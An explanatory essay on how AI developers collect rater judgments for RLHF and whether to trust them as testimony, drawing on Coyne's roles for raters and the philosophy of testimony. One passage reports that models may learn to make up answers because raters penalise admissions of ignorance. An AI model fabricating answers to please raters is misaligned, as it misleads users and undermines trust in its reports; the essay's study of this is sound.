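# When an AI developer should trust a rater's judgment as evidence of human values

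## How raters' judgments are collected and used, and what counts as testimony

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the answers their models produce, and then train the models to produce more of what those people preferred. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person who judges answers for a developer is a rater, and a single judgment, such as a choice between two answers or a score, is a rating. Developers use ratings because nobody has managed to write down what makes an answer helpful or decent in a form a computer could apply. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes ratings as a proxy for a scoring rule that nobody can write.

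A developer that trains on ratings relies on the word of people it mostly does not know. Philosophers have long argued about when that is reasonable. They call it testimony when someone says that something is so and a hearer treats this as a reason to believe it. Most people know their own date of birth only through testimony. Whether the philosophers' arguments apply to a rater's click depends on how developers collect and use the clicks.

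Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his brother keeps borrowing money, and asks whether to tell their parents. The chatbot produces answer A, which advises him to tell them, and answer B, which advises him to speak to his brother first. A paid, anonymous rater reads both and picks B.

### From a rating to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also picks up whatever the text contains, including harmful material. RLHF comes afterwards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps: raters rank outputs, the developer combines the rankings, a reward model learns from them to score any output, and further training pushes the AI system towards outputs that score well.

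The ranking is often a choice between two answers, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Many interfaces also let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. Anthropic still reduced each rating to A or B before training on it, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. An answer that first asked the user how much money was involved might have been better than both A and B.

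Some projects require more than a click from raters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Under one of the guides, replies should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Some prompts come with a summary of the user's past uses of the chatbot, so the rater in the brother case might know a little about the user, though hardly anything about the family.

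When several people rate the same pair, the developer has to combine their ratings. If seven of ten raters picked B, it can record either "B" or "70 per cent B". The first option is simpler but discards the three dissenting ratings.

The reward model is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its purpose is to stand in for raters on the countless answers that no rater will ever see. Developers usually connect its numbers to raters' choices by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

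P(rater picks B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that a rater picks B depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if B is one point ahead, and 95 per cent if B is three points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

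This formula makes the strong assumption that each answer has one score, the same for every rater, and that a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer does so by chance, more often when the two scores are close. If 73 of 100 raters pick B, the formula puts B about one point ahead. All 100 raters may have leaned mildly towards B and might have chosen differently on another day. Or 73 may have firmly believed in speaking to the brother first, while the other 27 came from families where parents are told about such things at once. Nobody is wavering in the second case, but the reward model gives the same score gap. Better raters would not fix this, because the formula allows only one score per answer.

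In the last step, the AI system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this step, so a rating can affect answers in cases very different from the one it was about. If the reward model learns to score "talk to the person first" highly in general, the system may offer that advice to people with quite different families. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, for instance by Direct Preference Optimization, whose derivation uses the same formula.

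Developers usually repeat the cycle. According to Lambert, ratings help most when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer needs new ratings as the model changes. A typical contract with a data company runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and a small contract costs around $500,000.

### Who the raters are

Some raters are crowd workers, who take on tasks through an online platform. In its September 2026 system card, the report published alongside its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. Other raters work under contract for data companies, which manage large workforces for developers. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than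 ten thousand contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, one of these data companies.

Mercor, which recruits specialists, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people whose new job is to teach AI to replace them. The feature mainly follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her work in content marketing to AI. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client". On her next project, she judged a chatbot's conversations with real users for such things as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026)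 finds similar workers in the better-paid part of the trade: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job and a side gig, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Ordinary users supply judgments too, without pay and usually without instructions. They click thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answer, or choose between two answers when it offers a pair. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and their developers can train on which one the user selects.

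Developers also differ in how they choose raters. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI looked for raters who agreed with its own researchers, and tended to reject anyone who did so less than 75 per cent of the time. In a study the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not screen for agreement. According to Coyne, they chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

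By late 2026 human ratings are one source of guidance among several. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a written constitution, and OpenAI has a public Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October, reorganised that document around five values. Developers also have AI models do the rating, often by written principles. Coyne reports that early studies found the results about as good as with human raters or better, at much lower cost. People still take part, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in Anthropic's account of its training when the next models came out in November. The proportions of human and AI feedback are unknown outside the companies, according to Lambert. The sources of guidance also overlap, since a rater may be applying the written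 specification. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, set out a plan to use the document as guidelines for the people who work on human feedback.

A developer can't get to know thousands of raters, so it tests their work. Gold questions are items, mixed in with the ordinary work, whose answers the developer has fixed in advance. Those answers make up the answer key. An attention check tests only whether the rater is reading, for instance by telling them which button to press. An agreement rate measures how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item, sometimes with a correction for chance matches.

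### Testimony, evidence and defeaters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with two cases in which someone tells you that your team won last night. In the first, the speaker is a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter. In the second, the speaker is a stranger, and you have no idea whether they usually tell the truth, but no reason to doubt them either. You are clearly justified in believing the friend. It is much less clear whether you are justified in believing the stranger, and an anonymous rater is more like the stranger.

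A belief is justified when the person who holds it has good enough grounds for it, whether or not it is true. If a friend misreads a score and tells you the wrong one, your belief is justified but false, while a lucky guess at the score would be true but unjustified. Evidence is anything that makes a claim more likely to be true. A wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain, and on most views so is a flatmate's remark that it is raining, but only the remark is testimony. Some philosophers hold that testimony justifies a belief in a way of its own, because the speaker vouches for what he says.

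A defeater is a reason to think that a statement is false or that its source is unreliable. For example, a traveller asks a passer-by for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. A street sign for the hotel that points the other way would be a defeater, because it suggests that the statement is false. The passer-by's admission that he arrived only this morning would also be a defeater, because he may well not know where the hotel is. Defeaters can themselves fail, for instance if the sign is old and the hotel has moved. Philosophers of all camps agree that the traveller shouldn't ignore defeaters, but reductionists hold that he also needs a positive reason to trust the passer-by, which non-reductionists deny.

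Raters' own conduct can also undermine their testimony. One contractor who has worked on models for various companies told Cox about choosing answers at random, or choosing the worst one, to sabotage the training. Other raters have lost their jobs for having an AI do the work. If a developer learned that the rater in the brother case had done either of these things, it would have a reason to set the rating aside, even if B is the better advice.

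A rater's click can be testimony even though it involves no words, just as a nod can. If the instructions ask which answer gives the better advice, a rater who picks B has told the developer that B does. A developer can also learn something from which of four pictures a Midjourney user keeps, as a grocer can from what shoppers buy, but the user isn't telling the developer anything by keeping it. A thumbs up is harder to classify, because it might be a verdict on the answer or just a thank-you.

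A developer has to check different things depending on whether a rater's judgment is testimony or simply a choice. If it is testimony, the developer has to check whether the rater was honest and in a position to know. A shopper's choice can't be a lie in the same way, so the grocer only has to work out what caused it, such as taste, price, or which shelf was nearer. A rater asked to pick "the one you prefer" could understand the job either way.

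A bathroom scale that shows three kilos too many every morning is reliable in one common statistical sense, because it gives the same reading each time, but unreliable in the philosophers' sense, because it is always wrong. Research on ratings often uses the statistical sense, so a paper that reports high "inter-rater reliability" may have shown only that raters agreed with one another. Here, reliability means a source's tendency to be right about the target, which is the fact that someone takes a rating as evidence for. Consistency means that a rater gives the same judgment when the same case comes back, perhaps in different words. For example, a rater who always favours the longer answer could be very consistent but not at all reliable.

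### What the developer has after one rating

In the brother case, the developer now has a line in a table with the user's question, the two answers and the letter B. That line would be the same whatever the rater's reason for choosing B. The rater may have chosen it because it is the wiser advice, because they would rather hear it, because they thought most people would, or because they were following a guide that favours cautious answers. Lambert notes that the opening of an answer can have an outsized effect on which one people choose, so B may just have had the better first sentence. The rater may also have been tired and clicked on the right-hand side.

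## What a rating is meant to be evidence of

We can't tell whether the rater in the brother case was right to pick B without knowing which question the choice was meant to answer. A rating can be meant as evidence of at least five things, and each would require the rater to know something different.

| Target | What B would mean | What the rater would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own preference | "I like B better" | Their own mind |
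| Most people's preference | "Most people would like B better" | How people in some particular population feel about money and family |
| The developer's rules | "B fits the guide better" | The guide, and how the developer applies it in doubtful cases |
| Factual correctness | "What B claims is true" | For instance, whether people borrow less after a private talk than after their parents step in |
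| Moral rightness | "Speaking to the brother first is the right thing to do" | What the user owes the brother and the parents, including any promise to keep the loans quiet |

The right choice can depend on what the rating is meant to show. Suppose a rater who grew up in a family that kept no secrets prefers A because they would want the parents told. They may also know that most people in their country would rather settle such things between siblings, so B would be the right choice if the rating is meant to show what most people prefer. If the developer's guide favours answers that ask for more information before giving advice, neither A nor B does well.

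A rater can be reliable about one target and unreliable about another. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) give the example of raters who prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question when an adequate one would be longer and harder to read. A model may even learn to make up an answer, because raters might mark it down for admitting that it doesn't know. Such ratings would be good evidence of what raters like to read but poor evidence of what is true.

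Coyne points out that raters can supply evidence about most people's preference in two ways. They can be good judges of what their community thinks, or they can belong to a representative sample and speak for themselves. A developer that confuses the two can go badly wrong even if every rater is right. Say 60 per cent of the public prefers B. If 100 randomly chosen raters each give their own preference, about 60 will pick B, and the Bradley-Terry formula will put B about 0.4 points ahead. If the developer instead asks what most people prefer, and all 100 raters know the public well, all 100 will pick B. If the developer then treats those answers as the raters' own preferences, training will keep pushing the two scores apart for as long as it runs, because no finite gap fits a unanimous result.

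Factual correctness is easier to check because the standard doesn't depend on the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how accurately people checked facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too heavily when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. Running the same test on the moral question in the brother case would require first settling which advice is right.

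A rater can also apply the developer's rules perfectly when the rules are bad. The founders of Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgment, distinguish the judge from the specification the judge applies. They point out that if the specification is wrong or incomplete, even a perfect judge will produce bad training.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne asks what purpose raters serve for a developer and describes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what a designer should do after reading the brother case and disagreeing with the rater.

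Suppose a rater picks B and the designer thinks A is better. In the extension role, the rater stands in for designers who don't have time to judge every case and tries to answer as they would, so the designer can change the rating to A. In the evidence role, the rater may know something the designer doesn't, so the disagreement is a reason for the designer to think again. In the authority role, the designer has a reason to go along with B even if she still thinks A is better and has learned nothing from the rater.

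Coyne thinks that a lone rater has no authority, but that a group of raters could have some if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed, at least implicitly, to accept its decisions. The group would then work like a small legislature. A rating given purely in this role is like a vote, which can be foolish or selfish but not false, because it has no target to match. The rater's reliability is therefore not at issue, as it is for extension, where the target is what the designers would have said.

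The rater's role affects how a developer should word its question. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence. For authority, a developer might ask whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. The role also affects how the developer should treat disagreement. If seven of ten raters pick B in the extension role, the other three have probably misjudged what the designers want, and the developer can simply record B. If the target is the community's view, the 70 per cent is the finding and the developer should keep it. In the authority role a majority vote may settle the matter, but the developer has to justify that on grounds of fairness. According to Coyne, the role also determines whether answer keys and agreement rates make sense as checks.

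Coyne chooses the raters' role by looking at what determines the right answer to the question. The correct dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, so raters should supply evidence. Offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive, so raters should supply evidence about the community. Whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral is largely up to the company, so extension is appropriate. Coyne uses the authority role for whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but he thinks the choice to decline needs democratic input.

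The brother case doesn't fit any one of these because it involves tone, a prediction about how the brother will react, and a moral question about loyalty. Coyne would have the developer split the rating into separate questions, each with suitable raters and instructions. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh a kind tone against a doubtful prediction. Coyne admits this and notes that the same three roles are available for that decision too.

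### The 2022 papers and the trouble with vague instructions

Coyne applies his scheme to the papers on two early systems. In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and preferred raters who agreed with them, which makes this a clear case of extension.

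Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classifies the resulting ratings as evidence, but that classification is less obvious. The researchers said they wanted to find out how well their training techniques worked, so they may not have needed a view on what the ratings were evidence of. Letting workers decide what the terms mean could also be a way of giving them authority.

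Coyne's reading of a DeepMind paper by Glaese and colleagues, from the same year, is also debatable. Their raters judged whether an answer broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne counts these judgments as evidence because the raters seem to be detecting something objective. But a rater who applies a developer's rule to a new case is also doing what Coyne calls extension.

Coyne's most practical complaint is about vague instructions. InstructGPT's raters were supposed to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater can't tell from this whether "helpful" means helpful by OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's, and may never notice the ambiguity. Coyne calls the result fragmentation. Suppose that, of ten raters on the brother case, four answer as they think the company would, three give their own view, and three guess at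 what most people would say. If seven of the ten pick B, the developer can record "70 per cent B", but that figure mixes answers to three different questions. It doesn't measure how many raters think B fits the company's policy, how many like B themselves, or how many people in general would. Coyne suggests that fragmentation partly explains why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but he has no experiment to support it, and he calls for research into how instructions affect raters.

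Coyne treats fragmentation as one form of self-defeat, in which parts of a project work against each other. He finds minor cases in both 2022 papers. OpenAI wanted raters who would reproduce its own judgments, but it also had candidates rate their own ability to identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests an interest in what the candidates knew. Anthropic otherwise left its raters to their own judgment, but it kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' views into the ratings. Coyne allows that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

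His other failure mode, misattribution, concerns what a developer tells the public. A company might announce that a cross-section of the public decides how its chatbot behaves, while its own staff write the guide and drop raters who disagree with them. The public may then hold the raters partly responsible for bad answers, even though the company kept most of the control.

### Whether the roles exclude one another

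Coyne holds that extension and authority can't be combined, because raters have no independence if the designers select them for agreement and can overrule them whenever they like. He thinks evidence and authority can be combined, though, and borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund: people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

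Extension and evidence usually conflict, because what the designers think and what is true are different standards. Coyne makes an exception for designers who want raters to look past the designers' own opinions. For example, if the designers want the chatbot to give whatever advice an experienced family counsellor would give, a rater can serve them only by working out what the counsellor would advise.

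A designer with that aim can't overrule the rater just because she would have picked A herself. She would need grounds for thinking that she knows better than the rater what counsellors advise, which means she is treating the rating as evidence. Although the designers chose the question, they no longer have a special claim to know the answer. The exception therefore also covers a developer that wants its chatbot to be helpful in fact, not just by its staff's standards.

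Extension and authority can also coexist within one project. Governments set up independent agencies and define their responsibilities in advance, as Coyne himself observes. A developer could likewise write the rules on dangerous requests itself and let a representative group decide how the chatbot should handle family quarrels. The two conflict only if the developer calls the group's decisions binding but reserves the right to reverse them.

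### Whether a click is testimony

Philosophers define testimony in several ways, and a rater's click meets some of the definitions more easily than others. On an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker testifies by offering a statement as evidence to people who need evidence on an open question, and must be competent to state the matter truly. A developer does have an open question, but on this definition an incompetent rater's click isn't testimony. The developer would therefore have to find out whether a rater was competent before it knew whether the rater had testified.

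Jennifer Lackey's definition avoids this problem. She counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends its content to convey some information, or if the hearer reasonably takes it that way. A careful rater who means to report that B is the better advice testifies in the first sense. A rater who clicks at random isn't reporting anything, but the click can still be testimony in the second sense if the developer has no reason to suspect it was random.

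Even on Lackey's definition, a click must have content, so vague instructions are a more basic problem than Coyne suggests. Choosing B can mean "B is better advice", "I like B" or "B fits the guide", depending on the question. If the rater and the developer understand the question differently, the developer will misread the answer and may form a false belief, even though the rater was honest, careful and right.

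Coyne thinks a rater who clicks on "the one you prefer" could be exercising authority rather than reporting something. Similarly, a Midjourney user who chooses a picture isn't reporting anything.

### Assurances and evidence

Even if a click is testimony, philosophers dispute why it gives the developer a reason to believe anything. Moran (2005) defends the assurance view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. On this view, telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If you see your host walk to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is, he also vouches for it, and you have what Moran calls a "right of complaint"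 if there isn't any.

The rival view is that a speaker's words are evidence like any other. Moran objects that evidence usually loses its value once we learn that someone put it there to influence us, as when a detective discovers that a cigarette butt was planted. People always choose their words to influence a hearer, so if words were merely evidence, we should distrust them all. Graham replies that the value of such evidence depends on why someone produced it. A planted cigarette butt misleads because the person who left it wanted to mislead, but someone else might leave a sign to help the finder. He adds that an assurance makes a claim more likely to be true, so it is reasonable to call it evidence too, though of a distinctive kind.

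The standard objection to the assurance view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Lackey, involves an eavesdropper. If your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and a stranger overhears, the stranger seems to have as good a reason to believe it as you do, although your friend assured only you. On Graham's reading, Moran can accept this. Only the police may enforce a speed limit, but the threat of enforcement gives every driver a reason to expect others to slow down. In the same way, your right to complain gives the stranger a reason to think your friend took care.

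Most ratings would be weak assurances. Graham observes that a person can hedge an assertion but not an assurance. A rater who thinks both answers are bad still has to pick one if the interface offers no way to say so, and the rater hardly vouches for an answer by picking it that way. The contractors who write critiques of ChatGPT's replies come closer to giving an assurance, because they give reasons that someone could later hold them to.

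Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?* (2012), defends the assurance view but concedes that an assurance can't settle whether to trust the person giving it. A dentist who stops drilling to assure a patient that he is qualified makes matters worse. The patient needs some background reason to think him competent and sincere. Likewise, a developer that doesn't know its raters can't use their assurances to decide whether to believe them, though the assurances may affect whom it can blame.

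### Raters as informants and as instruments

In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig distinguished a good informant from a mere source of information. A good informant, in Fricker's summary, is likely to be right, is open with what they know, and shows signs that let others recognise both. Someone at the top of a tree is a good informant about approaching predators. A source of information can be anything you can learn from, such as a thermometer. People can be sources too. If a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, you can learn that the afternoon was sunny without him telling you.

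Fricker links the distinction to the difference between trusting people and merely relying on them, using an example from Annette Baier. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he overslept, they might be late and annoyed, but he wouldn't have let them down. If a neighbour asked him the time and he gave a careless or dishonest answer, she could rightly resent it.

Developers often word their questions as if raters were informants who could explain their judgments, but then treat the answers as instrument readings, using only the rater's choice and ignoring the reasons for it. One advantage of this is that a developer can correct for a known bias, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads three kilos too high can subtract three. If raters favour long answers whatever their quality, a developer who knows this can adjust for length without asking raters to explain their choices.

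But a developer who treats raters only as instruments loses what they could report as informants, such as that the question is badly put, that both answers miss the point, or that the right advice depends on whether the brother has a gambling problem. Raters also know that their ratings are being read, and can change them for that reason. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers wanted the training to fail, so recalibration would not have addressed the problem.

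The two views also assign responsibility for errors differently. Suppose the chatbot learns to recommend a private talk first, and the advice goes badly for users whose brothers turn violent when confronted. If the rater was an instrument, the developer alone is at fault for relying on an instrument it hadn't checked. If the rater was an informant, they are responsible for making the comparison honestly and with reasonable care, but they never claimed that B would suit every family. The developer chose to generalise from their rating, so it bears most of the responsibility on either view.

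Coyne reaches a related conclusion from the roles he distinguishes. The extension role tends to leave responsibility entirely with the developer, while the evidence and authority roles shift some of it to the raters. He thinks there may be good reason to keep responsibility with developers, so that someone is clearly accountable for the harm a system does.

Fricker also allows that a hearer can move between the two attitudes. Someone who hears gossip may start to trust the speaker, then remember that he exaggerates and weigh his words as evidence instead. A developer can do the same with a rater. It may treat ratings as data when it looks for errors and still owe the raters honest instructions and a way to object.

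### Whether people are the source of human values by definition

Accuracy alone is becoming a weaker argument for human raters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and AI on a wide range of oversight tasks, and found that the AI was wrong and the humans were right on only 8.9 per cent of items. Combining their judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. The paper also argues that judgments about whether a model does what people want still need human grounding, especially in unfamiliar situations. These claims are compatible because the researchers needed a standard for the right answer to count the AI's errors, and people have to supply that standard when the question is what they want.

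Bridgers, Jain, Greig and colleagues put this more strongly in a post also titled *Human-AI Complementarity*, writing that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human values. When a commenter, Charlie Steiner, disagreed, Bridgers explained that they meant nothing is a human value unless people hold it. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. They did not mean that a random group of people would always describe its values correctly, since people can get their own values wrong, for example under time pressure or with poor incentives. Bridgers granted that "accuracy" was a misleading word and that it would have been better to call people the source of information about human values. Steiner agreed with that version.

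The argument is sound and rules out actions that nobody would endorse, but it doesn't make any one rating accurate. Nearly everyone else might reject an answer that one rater endorsed, and so might the rater after an hour's thought, so a single endorsement doesn't establish that the answer is in line with human values. Similarly, English means what its speakers use it to mean, so no outside authority could show that they are all wrong about the word "brother", but any one speaker can still misuse it.

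The argument also applies only to some targets. It is strongest for what the rater or most people prefer, because those are facts about people. It has no bearing on whether a medicine dose is correct, and the source of the developer's rules is the developer. For moral rightness, it depends on whether what people value determines what is right. If everyone can be wrong about a moral question, as many people once were about slavery, then people are not by definition the source of the answer.

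Steiner and the DeepMind researchers still disagreed about what to do. Bridgers and colleagues proposed to get better answers from people through deliberation, a wider range of cultural backgrounds, and incentives to think carefully. People would answer a series of questions, an AI would draft a constitution from their answers, and the people would then criticise the draft. Steiner thought that trying to make people more accurate in this way would fail, because people are inconsistent and their conclusions shift with what they have read or how someone frames an argument. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that allows for all this. He added that a sufficiently good AI could predict what a committee of people would say about a proposal, so the committee would not need to meet.

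Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate without consulting people. That is a good reply, but the quality of the test depends on the quality of people's answers. A developer that checked the AI's predictions against hurried clicks would learn how well the AI predicts those clicks, which may not reflect what the raters value.

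## Whether a developer needs positive reasons before trusting a rater

A table of ratings doesn't show which ones were made in a hurry. A developer that buys a million ratings can believe them until something looks wrong, or it can first look for a reason to think the raters are right. Philosophers have argued about the same choice for testimony in general since the eighteenth century. Most agree, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) points out, that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, but they disagree about how and when this happens.

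### The two conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists think that a hearer can justifiably believe a speaker only if both of these conditions hold, and that together they are enough:

(a) The hearer has positive reasons to think that the speaker's testimony is reliable, and these reasons don't themselves ultimately rest on testimony.

(b) The hearer has no defeater that still stands.

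Non-reductionists require only (b), because they think a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say. Reductionists get their name from thinking that the justification for believing testimony reduces to what the hearer has perceived, remembered and inferred. Non-reductionists think testimony is a source of justification in its own right, as eyesight is.

The two camps disagree only when the hearer has no evidence that the speaker is trustworthy or untrustworthy. Suppose a developer knows only that a rater picked B in the brother case. Non-reductionists would let the developer believe that B is the better advice, while reductionists would tell it to suspend judgment about which advice is better.

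Reductionism goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume wrote that we trust witnesses only "because we are accustomed to find a conformity" between what they say and the facts. He thought we would never trust anyone if experience hadn't taught us that people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust comes before reason. In his view, people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency, which he called credulity, to believe what they hear. He thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people lie only when something tempts them to. In a passage reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he says that credulity appears almost in infancy and that reason later sorts good teaching from bad.

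*証言の認識論* (山田, 2010), a Japanese survey of the debate, reports that the modern names derive from a 1973 article by Coady, who took Hume as his main opponent. In a 1992 book, Coady defended a view close to Reid's. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes this view as putting testimony largely on a par with perception, memory and deductive inference.

Tyler Burge gave non-reductionism another basis in 1993, which Graham sets out in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016). Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational speaker, and rational beings mostly have true beliefs, so an intelligible statement is a sign of truth. One objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, so a liar's reason is partly in conflict with itself. He concludes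 that a hearer can presume a speaker is sincere unless there is a special reason to suspect that the speaker is serving other interests.

Graham grants Burge's conclusion for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows. Something can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. A rabbit's alarm response has the function of detecting danger, yet most of its alarms may be false. Reason could likewise have the function of presenting the truth even if many people often said false things.

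### Testimony in general and this speaker in particular

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons have to show. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want reasons to think that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known local reductionist, defends the view in *Against Gullibility* (1994).

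Fricker thinks the global project is hopeless but also unnecessary. She calls testimony a "rag-bag category" because how often people are right depends on what they are talking about. A developer has good reason to agree. Most of what people say in a day may be true, but that includes remarks about the time, the weather and dinner, so it gives the developer very little information about how well raters choose between two pieces of family advice.

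Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere in making it and competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely said it, it would be true. A habitual liar can therefore be trustworthy about whether he has a headache. In the brother case, the developer would need to know both that the rater really thought B was better and that the rater's honest opinion on such a question would be right.

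She lets hearers assume by default that a speaker is sincere, as long as they watch for signs of dishonesty. They can also assume that a speaker is competent, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, what they had for breakfast, and their tastes. On other subjects, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. A rating that means "I like B better" falls under tastes, although psychologists may dispute how well people know their own tastes. A developer can't assume by default that raters are competent to judge what most people prefer, what fits the guide, what is true or what is right.

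Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, thinks that anyone who allows such defaults has in effect become a non-reductionist. Fricker answers that her defaults apply within an assessment that the hearer still has to carry out, and that the hearer would notice any signs of untrustworthiness. A presumptive right, as she understands it, is permission not to look for such signs. This difference can seem slight in conversation, where watching someone's face takes no effort, but a developer has to devote resources to checking a rater.

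### Objections to reductionism, and whether they apply to a firm

Most objections to reductionism concern what an ordinary person can be expected to do. A firm with a budget and a testing team can do more, so each objection needs to be reconsidered for that case.

Suppose I want to establish from experience that people generally tell the truth. I could check Alice's statements by asking Bill, but then I need a reason to trust Bill, and if Carly supplies it, I need a reason to trust Carly. The chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. This is a problem for global reductionists, who need to show that testimony is reliable in general. Local reductionists only need reasons to trust the particular report, which are much easier to get. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go to his house and see it.

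Shogenji thinks that even global reductionists can escape. Say you hear that it is snowing in Maine, and you see a southbound train with snow on its roof. This seems to confirm the report, but you may only believe that the train came from Maine because someone told you that southbound trains do. Shogenji's solution is to treat the reliability of testimony as a hypothesis that you are testing, not as something you assume. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally reliable, T the fact that people have told you these things, and N your observation of the snow. If C is true, the snow is more to be expected:

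P(N given C and T) > P(N given T)

It follows by the rules of probability that seeing the snow makes C more likely:

P(C given N and T) > P(C given T)

One snowy roof doesn't prove much, but everyone makes a great many such observations.

A developer can use the same method when ratings have consequences it can observe. If raters are good at picking the better of two computer programs, the programs they pick should crash less often. Advice about a brother also has consequences, but they happen in the user's family, and the developer will hear about them only if the user mentions them.

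The circle is a serious problem for a developer that checks raters only against other raters, or against an answer key written by similar people. Any general doubt about how well such people judge family advice also applies to the checkers. But the developer doesn't have to avoid all testimony. If it looks up a medicine dose in a reference work, it relies on the word of the pharmacists who wrote it. Condition (a), read strictly, forbids this, but Fricker would allow it, because by her standard a reason to trust a speaker is circular only if it relies on that same speaker's testimony.

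Coady also argued that nobody has had time to do enough checking. Most people have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood, or confirmed the geography of the world for themselves. Pigden's *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* explains that this counts against Hume because, although humanity as a whole may have plenty of experience of reliable witnesses, each of us knows about it mainly from other people. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* disputes that Hume's view was as individualistic as this objection assumes.

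Some reductionists reply that we know enough about human nature to trust people without checking what they say. For example, we know that making false statements tends to damage people's reputations, and that people want to avoid this. Shogenji points out that we have learned much of this from testimony too, so the difficulty remains. He relies instead on the many small confirmations we pick up without trying.

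A firm has much less excuse, because it can check a random sample instead of all million ratings. If it checked 1,000 and found 850 of them right, it could be about 95 per cent confident that between 83 and 87 per cent of the whole million were right. The main difficulty is finding somebody who knows which of the 1,000 are right. The firm can pay to find out whether a rating about a medicine dose is right, but in the brother case it may only get more opinions for its money.

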